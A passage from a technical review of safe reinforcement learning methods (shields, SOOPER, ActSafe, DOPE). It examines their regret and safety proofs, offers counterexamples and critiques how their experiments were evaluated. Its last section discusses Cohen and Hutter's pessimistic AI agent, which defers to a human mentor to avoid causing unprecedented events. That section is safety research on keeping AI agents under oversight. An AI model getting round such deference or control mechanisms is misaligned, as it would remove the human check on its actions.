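4. It accepts the action if all the ellipsoids lie within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise, the backup chooses the action.

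The shield repeats the check at the next step, so the learned policy can regain control. Early returns were dangerous for SOOPER, but here the proof accounts for them by adding up the risks. For each accepted action, the recovery it relies on would fail with probability at most $\epsilon_t$. A run can become unsafe only if one of these recoveries fails, so the probability of an unsafe run is at most the sum of the $\epsilon_t$. With a tolerance of 0.0001 per step, this bound is 2% over 200 steps and 10% over 1,000. (The results table lists a tolerance of 0.00001, but most of its bounds fit 0.0001.) For longer runs, the designer can shrink the tolerance over time so that the sum stays small.

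The weaker part of the argument is its claim that each recovery has so small a chance of failing. The method approximates the state distribution at every step by a Gaussian and treats the model's errors at successive steps as independent. Independent errors partly cancel, as with ActSafe's fresh draws at every step, so the ellipsoids can be too small when errors are correlated, for example because the whole floor is more slippery than expected.

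The ellipsoids are also too small for the stated tolerance. By default they extend 3.82 standard deviations from the mean, which covers 99.99% of a Gaussian in one dimension but only about 99.4% in four. To check the Gaussian approximation, Goodall drew 5,000 samples at each predicted step. The distributions were close to Gaussian overall, but in the obstacle-avoidance tasks they failed a skewness test at every step from the twelfth on. An outcome with a probability of 0.0001 occurs on average only once in 10,000 samples, so 5,000 samples provide little evidence about the rare outcomes that matter here.

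Calculating the ellipsoids directly is still much faster than simulating enough random runs. At a tolerance of 0.0001, a sampling method would need about 46,000 runs per check for 99% confidence. For a pole balanced on a cart, with a recovery of 20 steps, the direct calculation took 1.65 seconds, while simulating only 5,000 runs took 35.6 seconds. But 1.65 seconds is still about a hundred times longer than the racing car has for each action.

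Goodall tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. At the end of training, it prevented every safety violation. On seven tasks, it also matched or exceeded the reward of the other methods that had a perfect safety record. Some of those methods had an easier problem, because they knew the dynamics exactly and faced no disturbances. However, on a version of the cart and pole that rewards movement, the shielded agent earned a reward of 30.7, while a standard constrained algorithm earned 152 and stayed safe in 98% of runs.

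The agent begins with random experience, and the perfect record does not include the safety violations that occurred before the Gaussian process had enough data to be well calibrated. The theorem assumes a calibrated model, so it does not cover this early period, when safe exploration matters most. The experiments also used the true equations of motion to construct the backup controllers, and a designer who has to learn the dynamics would not have those equations.

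In the most complex task, a one-legged hopping robot with 11 state variables, the invariant set was so small that the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The robot stayed upright and earned the full reward for doing so, but only because the backup was always in control.

### Averages, individual states and fallbacks

| Design | What it limits | When it computes | If nothing passes |
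|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | Expected cost if the safe prior takes over after the next action | Mostly between episodes | The safe prior finishes the episode |
| ActSafe | Expected cost of the whole episode | Between episodes | The agent reruns a policy known to be safe |
| SageDynX | Every state in the plan, for all plausible dynamics and bounded noise | During the run, about 32 ms per plan | The agent follows its previous plan to the safe region |
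| Goodall's shield | Probability that a recovery fails | During the run, 1.65 s per check on the cart and pole | The backup chooses the action |

The right choice depends partly on what counts as harm. If the car can survive light contact with a tyre, ActSafe can allow a little of it in exchange for a faster route. SageDynX would reject any plan in which contact was possible. That is too strict when contact would only scrape a tyre, but closer to what most people would want for a car driving near pedestrians.

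The methods also differ in how far ahead they must predict. ActSafe has to predict the cost of a complete episode, which is 600 steps for a ten-second run. SageDynX and the shield only have to predict until the system could be back in a safe region, which is about 30 steps for a car that can brake in half a second. A machine with no safe region nearby, like an aircraft far from a runway, needs a much longer plan, and the set of possible states may grow too large before the plan ends.

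A designer could combine the two approaches by checking a policy's expected cost before the episode and using a shield against individual disasters during it. The check would then have to simulate the policy together with the shield, because each override changes what happens next. A backup that brakes inside a hazard zone can accumulate a higher cost than the policy it replaces.

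## How the agent learns to do better than its safe prior

An agent can pass every safety check and still never find the best safe policy. Suppose the car has a budget of 10 and a choice of three routes past the tyres:

| Route | Plausible reward | Pessimistic cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 5 (well known) | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 3 to 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Close | 7 to 9 | 12 | 2 |

The close route is the best and is well within budget, but it fails the check because the error bars near the tyres are still large. Of the other two, an agent that seeks reward always picks the wide route. Optimism about reward does not change this, because even the most favourable estimate for the middle route is below 5. But one run on the middle route would give the agent data from nearer the tyres, which could bring the close route's pessimistic cost below 10. The agent would lose at most 2 in reward on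 that run and, if the close route then passed the check, gain at least 2 on every later one.

Repeating the wide route does little to reduce the agent's uncertainty elsewhere. In the running example of a Gaussian process, one observation at $z=0$ leaves a standard deviation of 0.99 at $z=2$, and a million more at $z=0$ still leave it at 0.99. Adding one observation at $z=1$ lowers it to 0.74. The agent therefore has to collect data at the edge of what the check allows. As and colleagues use "safe set" for the policies that pass the check and "expansion" for the growth of that set. They point out that standard exploration methods aim only at reward and do nothing to expand the safe set.

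### A bonus for uncertainty in small problems

DOPE, Bura and colleagues' algorithm for problems with finitely many states, counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Its error bars shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that count. When it plans an episode, it adds a penalty to the cost and a bonus to the reward, both proportional to the error bars.

A short argument shows how large the bonus must be. Let $d_b$ be the expected cost of the baseline policy, $T$ the length of an episode and $e$ the sum of the penalties over an episode. The best safe policy may use the whole budget $d$, so it fails the check once the penalties are added. But the agent could follow the baseline with probability $p$ and the best safe policy otherwise. The penalised cost is then at most

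$$(1-p)\,d + p\,d_b + e,$$

which is within budget if $p = e/(d-d_b)$. With a reward of at most 1 per step, this mixture loses at most $pT = eT/(d-d_b)$. A bonus of $T/(d-d_b)$ per unit of penalty makes up for the loss. DOPE uses this ratio for uncertainty about the dynamics, and three times as much for uncertainty about rewards and costs. The closer the baseline is to the budget, the larger the bonus has to be.

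At first the penalties are so large that the planning problem may have no solution, so DOPE runs only the baseline. The formula for this waiting period is $S^2AT^4/(d-d_b)^2$ episodes, before constants and logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $T$ the number of steps per episode, $d$ the budget and $d_b$ the baseline's cost. One test problem, a device that streams media over a wireless link, has 21 states (the buffer levels), two actions, ten steps per episode, a budget of 5 and a baseline cost of 1, which gives about 550,000 episodes.

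Regret is the reward lost compared with the best safe policy, summed over all episodes. DOPE's regret over $N$ episodes grows at most like $ST^3\sqrt{AN}/(d-d_b)$, up to logarithmic factors. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reduces $T^3$ to $T^{2.5}$. If the gap $d-d_b$ is proportional to $T$, the new bound grows with $T$ as slowly as any algorithm's can. The paper also corrects a flaw in DOPE's penalty, which could rise with new data even though the proof requires that it never does. However, the paper's own penalty includes a term of at least $10^4S^2T^2$ divided by the number of visits. In the streaming problem, this term exceeds the highest possible total cost until the agent has tried a given action in a given state 44 million times.

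### Exploring first and pursuing reward later

An agent with continuous states cannot count visits, but it can use the model's standard deviation instead. In its first stage, ActSafe ignores the task and picks the safe policy that could pass through the most uncertainty:

$$\max_{\pi\in\mathcal S_n}\;\max_{\tilde f\in\mathcal F_n}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,a_t)\|\right].$$

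In the example above, the agent would drive the middle route. As the error bars shrink, more policies join the safe set $\mathcal S_n$, and after $n^*$ episodes the agent starts to maximise reward.

As and colleagues prove how large $n^*$ must be for the final policy's reward to be within $\epsilon$ of the best the agent can reach. Write $\Gamma_m$ for the maximum information gain from $m$ observations, to keep it apart from the discount factor $\gamma$. The condition is

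$$\frac{n^*}{\Gamma_{n^*}\,\beta_{n^*}^4}\;\ge\;\frac{(H+1)\,T^6\,G^4}{\epsilon^2}\cdot\frac{d_s\sigma_0^2}{\ln(1+\sigma_0^2/\sigma_\omega^2)},$$

where $H$ is the number of times the safe set has to expand, $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation before any data, and $G$ is $(1+\sqrt{d_s})/\sigma_\omega$ times the largest of $\sigma_0$ and the maximum reward and cost per step.

The sixth power comes from how errors add up over an episode. After $N$ exploratory episodes, the total uncertainty along any policy in the safe set is at most of order $T^2\beta\sqrt{\Gamma/N}$. An error early in the episode can affect all later costs, so the error in a policy's predicted cost can be larger by another factor of $T\beta$. To keep $T^3\beta^2\sqrt{\Gamma/N}$ below $\epsilon$, $N$ must be at least of order $T^6\beta^4\Gamma/\epsilon^2$. Because $\Gamma$ and $\beta$ also grow with the number of episodes,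 doubling the episode length multiplies the bound by more than 64.

With $T=100$, $\sigma_\omega=0.1$, four state dimensions, $\sigma_0=1$, rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, and a single expansion, the bound exceeds $10^{16}$ episodes even for $\epsilon=10$, a tenth of the highest possible reward. For a ten-second, 600-step run of the car, it is at least 46,656 times larger. The theorem shows that exploration eventually ends, but the bound is too large to help a designer decide how long to let it run. The guarantee also covers only policies that the agent can reach through gradual changes, each with some budget to spare.

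In experiments the first stage is much shorter. As and colleagues compared ActSafe with three other ways to explore on a cart-pole swing-up task that gives reward only near the goal. An agent that only sought reward and one that acted at random both failed to find a useful policy. An agent that added an uncertainty bonus to the task reward succeeded, but ActSafe did better. Rare rewards are hard to find even without a safety constraint, so the reward-seeking agent's failure does not prove that it got stuck at the edge of its safe set.

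On the same task, ActSafe had learned the dynamics well enough after a million steps, while an explorer without any safety constraint needed 1.25 million, probably because it had a larger region to explore. Staying safe can therefore speed up learning when the states that matter for the task are safe.

### Training in a problem that ends where the test fails

Wendl and colleagues object that a separate exploration stage makes the agent learn a policy unrelated to its task. SOOPER instead trains one policy both to explore and to perform the task, in a simulated problem that differs from the real one in three ways.

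First, a simulated run ends as soon as an action fails the safety test. Second, the agent then receives a final reward $\underline V_r(s)$ equal to the safe prior's pessimistic value, which is the lowest expected total reward the prior could earn from state $s$ under any plausible dynamics. Third, every step carries a bonus for uncertainty. If $\tau$ is the step at which an action first fails, the agent maximises

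$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda_b\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\Big)+\gamma^\tau\,\underline V_r(s_\tau)\right]$$

under the mean model. (Wendl and colleagues' formula also pays the bonus for the rejected action. That seems a mistake, since the car never carries the action out and learns nothing from it.)

The agent learns the value of a takeover from the final reward. Ignoring the discount and the bonus, suppose the car can earn 5 by heading for a narrow gap before the test fails, after which the prior would earn at least 20. If a different line never fails the test and earns 35, the agent learns to take it. If that line earned only 22, the agent would head for the gap and let the prior finish. In SAILR, the designer chooses the corresponding reward. The agent avoids useful takeovers if this reward is too low and seeks takeovers out if it is too high.

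The simulated problem has no separate cost constraint, so standard reinforcement learning methods can solve it. But the test depends on the time step and the cost so far, while Wendl and colleagues define the policy as a function of the state alone. The same action in the same state may therefore end one run but not another, and the policy's input is identical in both cases. Adding the time step and the cost so far to that input would fix this.

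### The regret bound

Wendl and colleagues' Theorem 2 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SOOPER stays within budget in every episode and its regret satisfies

$$R(N)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi^*,f)-J_r(\bar\pi_n,f)\big)\;\le\;\mathcal O\!\left(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\sqrt N\right).$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best safe policy and $\bar\pi_n$ is the agent's policy in episode $n$, including any takeover. The number of observations is of order $N\log N$ because episodes in the proof slowly get longer. With $\gamma=0.99$, episode 100 lasts about 458 steps.

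The proof splits each episode's regret into two parts. One part is what the best safe policy would lose if it had to pass the test. According to the proof, the test would never stop this policy if the model were perfect. With an imperfect model, the uncertainty penalty can cause false rejections, and the proof bounds their probability by the uncertainty divided by a safety gap $\delta_c$. This gap is the closest the best safe policy ever comes to the budget if the prior takes over after its next action.

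The other part is the difference between the best policy for the simulated problem and the one the agent trained. Ordinary optimism bounds this difference, because the bonus makes the trained policy's value in simulation at least as high as the best policy's true value. The difference is therefore at most the amount by which the simulation overestimates the trained policy's value, which is again proportional to the model's uncertainty along the run.

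Both parts therefore shrink as the agent collects data. Over $N$ episodes, the uncertainties along the real runs add up to at most order $\sqrt{N\Gamma}$. This sum's multiplier grows like $\beta^6$, and $\beta$ grows like $\sqrt\Gamma$, so the product is at most of order $\Gamma^3\sqrt{N\Gamma}=\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$.

The power of $\Gamma$ could be lower. The first part of the regret has a factor of order $\beta^3$, which the proof squares when it moves from simulated runs to real ones. Elsewhere in the proof, the same step only multiplies by a factor of order $\beta$. Doing that here would give $\beta^4$ and a bound of $\Gamma^{5/2}\sqrt N$.

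### When the bound guarantees progress

A regret bound is informative only if it is sublinear, meaning that the average regret per episode goes to zero. For SOOPER's bound, $\Gamma^7$ must grow more slowly than $N$. Linear and squared-exponential kernels meet this condition because their information gain grows only like a power of a logarithm. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness $\nu$ and $d_z$ input dimensions, $\Gamma$ grows like $N^{d_z/(2\nu+d_z)}$ up to logarithmic factors, so the condition is

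$$\frac{7d_z}{2\nu+d_z}<1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \nu>3d_z .$$

The car has six input dimensions:

| Guarantee | Must grow more slowly than the amount of data | Matérn smoothness | For the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average error bar shrinks | $\Gamma^2$ | $\nu>d_z/2$ | $\nu>3$ |
| ActSafe's exploration ends | $\Gamma^3$ | $\nu>d_z$ | $\nu>6$ |
| SOOPER's regret, with the power 5/2 | $\Gamma^5$ | $\nu>2d_z$ | $\nu>12$ |
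| SOOPER's regret, as published | $\Gamma^7$ | $\nu>3d_z$ | $\nu>18$ |

Functions with $\nu>18$ are so smooth that the Matérn kernel has little advantage over the squared-exponential kernel. Even with the squared-exponential kernel, six input dimensions and all constants set to 1, the published bound falls below $N$ only after more than $10^{80}$ episodes. Like ActSafe's bound, it describes asymptotic behavior.

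### What the proof needs from the prior and the safety theorem

The proof requires a prior that acts at random and incurs no more cost than the best safe policy from any state. The randomness matters because the agent gets no data from actions the test rejects, but the prior occasionally takes similar ones.

The safety gap $\delta_c$ is a bigger problem because the bound grows with $1/\delta_c^2$. The best safe policy often uses nearly the whole budget, since using more of it usually increases reward. Wendl and colleagues assume that this policy stays strictly within budget, but the gap can still be arbitrarily small, which makes the bound arbitrarily large.

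The budget half of Theorem 2 comes directly from the safety theorem, which fails when outcomes are random. The regret half fails for a related reason, as the following example shows (again not from a published source). Suppose there is no discounting and the budget is 2. At the first step, whatever the car does, noise pushes it into a tyre in one run out of ten, at a cost of 10. After that, a fast route earns a reward of 10 and the safe prior's slow route earns 4, both at no further cost. The best safe policy always takes the fast route, and its expected cost of 1 is within the budget.

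SOOPER also takes the fast route in nine runs out of ten. In the other run, the cost so far is 10, every action fails the test, and the prior takes over. The average reward is $0.9\times10+0.1\times4=9.4$, so the agent loses an average of 0.6 per episode however much it learns. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to $N$, even with a kernel for which the theorem guarantees sublinear growth.

The proof derives $\delta_c > 0$ from the fact that the best safe policy is within budget on average. This does not follow, because $\delta_c$ is a minimum over all possible histories, and after the collision the distance from the budget is $2-10=-8$. The theorem needs the extra assumption that the best safe policy keeps this distance positive in every history. An agent that kept an account of the expected cost its decisions add, as described earlier, would avoid the loss in this example, because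 its balance would stay at 1 after the collision and it could continue on the fast route.

### Removing the termination and changing the bonus

Wendl and colleagues tested the termination rule by training the policy without it on two simulated tasks, the cart and pole and the racing car. The safety test still ran during real episodes. With termination, the agent's costs fell during training and the prior took over less and less often. Without it, costs stayed high. The agent kept proposing actions that the test rejected, because its training didn't account for the prior taking over. The comparison removed the early ending and the final reward together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

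Another variant used a standard constrained solver called CRPO to train the policy directly on the costs. With the safety test in place, this variant also learned safely, but more slowly than SOOPER, and it reached lower rewards in all the simulated tasks. This suggests that it helps to train the policy on the same takeovers it will meet in real episodes.

The size of the bonus has to be tuned, because the one used in the proof is too large to be practical. In the earlier example with a proven penalty multiplier of 8,910, and with rewards of at most 1 per step, the exploration part of the bonus multiplier alone is 53,460. If the uncertainty is the same everywhere, the total bonus exceeds the highest possible task reward of 100 once the uncertainty is above about 0.00002. With this bonus, SOOPER would explore almost without regard to the task until its model was nearly perfect, much like ActSafe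 in its first stage.

On the cart and pole, Wendl and colleagues varied the size of the whole bonus and found that average regret was lowest at an intermediate size. With a smaller bonus, the agent explored too little to expand its safe set, and with a larger one, it spent too many episodes on uncertain but unrewarding behaviour. The size mattered less as training went on, because the bonus fades as the error bars shrink. But an agent whose bonus is too small may stay on the wide route permanently, so a designer should probably err towards a larger one if there are enough episodes.

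## What the experiments show

Working versions of ActSafe and SOOPER use tuned settings and, in larger problems, ensembles of neural networks. No theorem covers these versions, so evidence of their safety has to come from tests.

### ActSafe on a pendulum and a cart

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on a simulated pendulum with a speed limit of 6 and a simulated cart-pole whose cart should stay within 0.5 of the centre. The cost at each step is the amount by which the system exceeds its limit. The budget for an episode is 0 for the pendulum and 0.75 for the cart-pole. The agent explored for ten episodes, ignoring reward, and then used its model to plan a swing-up.

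ActSafe incurred no cost during exploration in either task. A version that planned with the mean model alone was unsafe, and so was OPAX, an explorer with no safety constraint. The mean-model version is the more informative comparison because it differs from ActSafe only in its lack of pessimism. Vignola and colleagues later found that their own algorithm was also unsafe on the same two systems when they removed its pessimism.

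ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward than either unsafe method achieved. Some loss of reward is unavoidable if the best swing-up passes close to a limit. But the cart's budget allowed a little cost and ActSafe incurred none, so its worst-case estimate was probably stricter than necessary.

### ActSafe with camera images

As and colleagues ran larger tests in Safety Gym, where a simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The agent receives only camera images and makes predictions with an ensemble of neural networks. The networks start with random weights, which contain no information about hazards, so the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data (200 episodes of 1,000 steps) with no safety requirement.

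As and colleagues compare this warm-up to data collection under supervision and point out that it makes up less than 5% of the data. Such a warm-up is reasonable for a simulated robot, but 200 episodes of unrestricted driving could destroy a real one. The warm-up also covers the period when the agent knows least and safe exploration is hardest.

In ten runs with different random seeds, ActSafe violated the constraint much less after the warm-up than three other methods did. One of them, LAMBDA, an earlier algorithm from the same group, earned slightly more reward than ActSafe. ActSafe did not eliminate violations. In three harder tasks with rare rewards, for example, it exceeded the budget once.

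The budget in these tasks is 25 per episode, and each step inside a hazard zone uses 1, so a robot that spends 25 of its 1,000 steps in hazard zones counts as safe. In the cart-pole task with rare rewards, the budget is 100 for an episode of 1,000 steps. Such budgets are useful for comparing algorithms, but few people would call a machine safe if it spent a tenth of its time outside its limits.

Pessimism alone did not keep ActSafe within its cost budget. ActSafe normally uses a log-barrier solver, whose penalty grows as a policy's estimated cost approaches the budget. When As and colleagues substituted an augmented Lagrangian solver, which raises its penalty in response to violations, ActSafe exceeded the budget during learning. A pessimistic estimate does little to prevent this if the solver returns policies whose estimated cost is over the budget. SOOPER is less exposed to this problem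 because it tests each action again during the run.

Another experiment replaced the warm-up with training in a simulator. The agent trained for 300,000 steps in one version of a Safety Gym task and then moved to a version with different motor strength and floor damping. This setup is closer to how an engineer would prepare a real robot, and SOOPER's experiments start in a similar way. Without pessimism and the log-barrier solver, the move to the second version was not always safe.

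### SOOPER on five simulated tasks

Wendl and colleagues trained a safe prior for each of five tasks and then let SOOPER continue learning under different physics. Three of the tasks come from the Real-World Reinforcement Learning benchmark, one from Safety Gym and one from a racing-car simulator.

| Task | What incurs a cost | Difference in the prior's training |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Cart outside its permitted range | Varied pole length and motor strength |
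| Walker | Joints moving too fast | Varied torso length and motor strength |
| Humanoid | Joints beyond their position limits | Varied friction and hip motor strength |
| Point robot | Disturbing vases, entering hazard zones | Varied drive and steering strength |
| Racing car | Hitting obstacles, leaving the arena | No forces between tyres and ground |

In the first four tasks, the designers knew which physical properties would vary and could prepare the prior for them. The racing car task is a harder test because its training simulator omits part of the physics.

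Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR and two standard constrained solvers, CRPO and a primal-dual method, starting all of them from the same prior for each task. They ran every experiment with five random seeds and averaged 128 runs for each estimate of reward or cost. They reported the highest average cost at any point in training, which is a strict measure because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be above the highest true cost.

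By this measure, SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five tasks. Its final reward was about the same as or higher than that of any other method that stayed within the budget. The two standard solvers don't guarantee safety during learning, so their violations are expected, but an engineer would probably use such solvers to fine-tune a policy. The experiment did not include ActSafe, so it does not show how much SOOPER gains by dropping the separate exploration phase.

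The costs in these results are undiscounted. Since costs are never negative, the undiscounted total is at least as large as the discounted one, so it is harder to keep below the same budget. The theorem concerns only discounted costs, so it would not have implied this success even if it were correct.

SOOPER's extra steps, such as marking where simulated runs should end, did not noticeably slow training compared with the other model-based methods. Wendl and colleagues measured training speed as environment steps per second of computing time, averaged over the five tasks. This does not measure the delay before each action.

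### How much pessimism is enough

Wendl and colleagues repeated the cart and pole training with different values of the penalty multiplier $\lambda$. Larger values kept the cost within the budget more reliably but produced somewhat lower rewards. The agent still learned well at the larger values, so even those were probably far below the size used in the proof, at which the agent would reject every action.

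The small loss of reward suggests that a designer who is unsure should choose a large $\lambda$, but this is only one task, and the right value depends on the scale of the costs, the accuracy of the model and the length of a run. Finding out where $\lambda$ becomes too small requires running the agent with values that are too small. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine each failed setting can cause an accident. The designer therefore has to tune $\lambda$ in a simulator and hope that the model's errors are similar on the real machine.

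ActSafe's image experiments have the same weakness, because As and colleagues also treated $\lambda$ as a setting to tune. Together with the Gaussian process tests, these experiments are good evidence that accounting for model uncertainty reduces violations, but much weaker evidence that a particular amount of pessimism will be enough on a new system.

### Random disturbances

The main SOOPER experiments added no random disturbances, so they hardly test the case in which the safety theorem fails. Wendl and colleagues came closer to testing it in the experiment described earlier, where SOOPER stayed within the budget despite random errors in every action. They drew the errors from a uniform distribution and tried six maximum sizes, from 0 to 0.25. Even the largest errors did not reduce the reward.

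This kind of disturbance is mild for one that can reach 0.25 at each step. A uniform error between $-0.25$ and 0.25 has a standard deviation of 0.14, and the errors largely cancel because they are independent from step to step. Over 60 steps, the average error has a standard deviation of only about 0.02. A steering system that always pulled 0.25 to the left would be a harder test. The errors are also bounded, so the rare violent push that causes the problem in the robot-and-edge counterexample cannot occur.

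The experiment shows that moderate, bounded disturbances did not use up the safety margin of the priors tested. Wendl and colleagues conclude that the results agree with their theorem and that safety holds for a very general class of noise, provided the prior is safe. The experiment cannot support a claim that general, and the counterexample contradicts it even for Gaussian noise.

### Images and recorded data

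Wendl and colleagues also tested SOOPER on the cart and pole task using images, giving the agent three consecutive greyscale frames of 64 by 64 pixels. A network trained beforehand under altered physics compressed the frames into a short list of numbers, and SOOPER learned its dynamics model on those numbers. SOOPER came close to the best possible reward and, according to Wendl and colleagues, was the only method compared that kept within the budget throughout.

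The result shows that SOOPER does not need direct measurements of position and speed. But the background never changes, and the network that compresses the images had already learned this task. Research on drifting predictions also found that an image-based model can become confident for the wrong reasons, and such errors have few chances to cause harm in a single task with simple images.

In the test described above, with 2 million recorded steps of the point-robot task, SOOPER earned more reward than the competing methods, which started from the same priors. At Safety Gym's usual episode length, 2 million steps make 2,000 episodes, far more than most owners of a physical robot could record.

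### The racing car

The experiment on a real car is the strongest evidence that the method can work outside a simulator. The motors respond late and the camera system that tracks the car adds more delay, so the agent always acts on slightly old information. In five separate training runs that started from a simulator-trained prior, the average reward rose to about twice the prior's, while the average cost stayed within the limit. Starting from a prior trained on 25,000 steps recorded on the car also led to higher rewards within the limit.

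A car can earn twice the reward without driving twice as fast. The reward at each step is the distance gained towards the goal, plus 1 whenever the car is within 0.3 of the goal, minus small penalties for large or jerky commands. In a successful run, the distance gained adds up to the starting distance at any speed, so most of the difference in reward between two such runs comes from the time spent at the goal. In a 300-step run that starts 2 metres away, a car that arrives after 240 steps and stays there earns about 62, ignoring penalties. A car that arrives a quarter sooner, after 180 steps, and stays there earns about 122, almost twice as much.

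The cost is better designed than in most of the simulated tasks because it reflects how severe a collision is. While the car is touching an obstacle, the cost of each step equals the car's kinetic energy, so a hit at twice the speed has four times the cost. A policy that brushes a tyre slowly is therefore rated much safer than one that rams it. Leaving the arena has a cost of 1 per step.

The published cost curves show the mean and standard error over the five training runs, which can hide an unsafe run. Suppose the budget is 10, four runs have a cost of 7 and the fifth has a cost of 12. The mean is 8 and the standard error is 1, so the whole band from 7 to 9 is below the budget even though one car in five exceeded it. Nothing suggests that this happened here, but the guarantee is supposed to apply to each car that learns, so the cost of the worst training run would be a more direct check.

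### Why rare disasters are hard to test

An average over 128 runs can easily miss a rare accident. Suppose one run in 1,000 ends in a crash with a cost of 5,000 and the others cost nothing. The expected cost is 5, so the policy is unsafe if the budget is 2. But 88% of batches of 128 runs would contain no crash and give an estimated cost of 0.

Repeated measurements help if the danger persists. If 50 successive policies all had the same fault, the chance of seeing no crash in any of their 6,400 runs would be about 0.2%. But if only one policy had the fault, as can happen when an agent changes its policy after every episode, the estimate would probably miss it.

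The main problem is that the simulated tasks contain few disasters, and more runs would not solve it. In the point-robot task, no step can cost more than 3, and a collision has no lasting effect on the robot. SOOPER's test works best, even in theory, for frequent, modest costs like these, so good results on these tasks do not show that it can prevent a rare event with a very high cost.

Experiments on hardware involve far fewer runs. Vignola and colleagues' tests on the same type of car consisted of three repetitions of 75 episodes, or 225 in total. Even if no episode had included a serious crash, the data would still be compatible at 95% confidence with a serious crash rate of up to about 1.3% per episode, assuming the rate was constant. That rate may be acceptable for a model car among tyres but would be far too high for a vehicle near people.

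A better benchmark would include a few states that are hard to reach but extremely harmful, and random disturbances that occasionally push the agent towards them. Researchers could run the benchmark millions of times in simulation, or start many runs near the dangerous states. The robot beside an edge is simple enough for a first test, and SOOPER would probably fail it.

### Later comparisons

No one appears to have independently replicated the ActSafe or SOOPER experiments. The closest thing is the comparison by Vignola and colleagues described earlier, in which their own method earned more reward than SOOPER. Four of SOOPER's six authors worked on that comparison, so they knew how to run SOOPER properly, but they were also proposing its successor.

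The researchers trained five priors from recorded data, then ran each algorithm five times from each prior. SOOPER's prior policy and cost estimates came from the same data that its competitor used. MBPO, a standard model-based algorithm without pessimism, exceeded the budget in some of the five tasks.

The published curves show the range that contains 95% of the 25 runs, which reveals unsafe runs better than a standard error does. However, the 25 runs share only five priors, all from recorded data. SOOPER relies on its prior as both a starting point and a fallback, so the ranking might change with priors from a simulator.

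Work by other groups supports the general idea with different algorithms. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns which actions would make a later failure unavoidable, and uses a learned model to account for uncertainty. It applies a stricter measure of safety, counting every state that violates the constraint as unsafe, with no allowance for moderate harm. On a cart-pole task and a walking robot with 17 state variables, the method reduced failures during training by a factor of at least 100 compared with established safe learning methods, but did not eliminate them. Its control performance was as good as theirs or better.

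*CAPSULE* (2026) uses an ensemble of networks to correct actions before the agent takes them. On a simulated hopping robot, it had the fewest violations of the methods compared. TRPO-Lag, a standard constrained algorithm, had the most violations and earned higher rewards, because it ignored the limits. Each evaluation used ten episodes, so a single evaluation would miss a failure that occurs in one episode out of a hundred about 90% of the time.

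## The same rule with general world models

AI safety researchers have proposed much the same rule for AI agents that run a laboratory or a company's computers. Unlike a racing car among tyres, such an agent doesn't have a small number of state variables, dynamics that change gradually, or collisions that sensors can measure. The agent uses a probability distribution over many different models of the world instead of a Gaussian process. Instead of relying on a safe prior, it hands control to a human mentor or does nothing.

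### The worst of the plausible models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define such an agent mathematically, ignoring computing time. A world model here is any rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, based on the next action and the whole history. The agent starts with a countable list of models, gives each a positive prior probability, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a number $\beta$. A plan's value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is its lowest expected reward under any of the selected models, and the agent prefers the plan with the highest value.

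Suppose there are four models and two plans:

| Model | Probability | Value of the familiar plan | Value of the new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0.02 | 0 | 0.9 |

With $\beta=0.85$ the agent keeps A and B and chooses the new plan. With $\beta=0.95$ it also keeps C, which reduces the new plan's value to 0, so it chooses the familiar one. With $\beta=0.99$ it keeps all four models and both plans are worth 0, so it asks the mentor to choose the action.

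This agent has no separate cost function, so harm matters only if it reduces reward. Pessimism about reward would normally stop an agent from learning anything new, but here the mentor does the exploring. In SOOPER, by contrast, the agent explores and the fallback is the familiar option.

The agent therefore also has to ask for help when it sees no danger. At each step, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount. If the mentor's value is 0.9, the agent's is 0.5 and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 20%.

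Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They do not prove how long this takes. Both results assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the models the agent considers.

### Events without precedent

The main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that a program could recognise from the history within set limits on time and memory. Nobody has to write that program or even think of the event. With probability at least

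$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time. Either the mentor takes the action that causes it, or $E$ never happens. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true environment $\mu$, and $c_E$ is explained by the proof.

The agent's list contains a twin $\mu_E$ of the true environment, which behaves identically until $E$ happens and gives no reward afterwards. Observations before $E$ can't distinguish the two, so the twin's probability stays at a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true environment's. As long as the agent keeps the twin among its plausible models, any plan that would immediately cause $E$ has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent picks another plan or defers.

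If $w(\mu)$ and $c_E$ are both 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires $1-\beta$ to be at most $10^{-8}$. Cohen and Hutter reply that if the mentor acted alone at first, the data would raise the probability of the true environment. If that probability rose to 0.5, $1-\beta$ could be 500 times larger. But no data can change $c_E$ before the event, so events that take a long program to describe still need a $\beta$ extremely close to 1.

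The theorem also applies to harmless events. For example, the first successful treatment of a disease has a twin environment, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave that treatment to its mentor.

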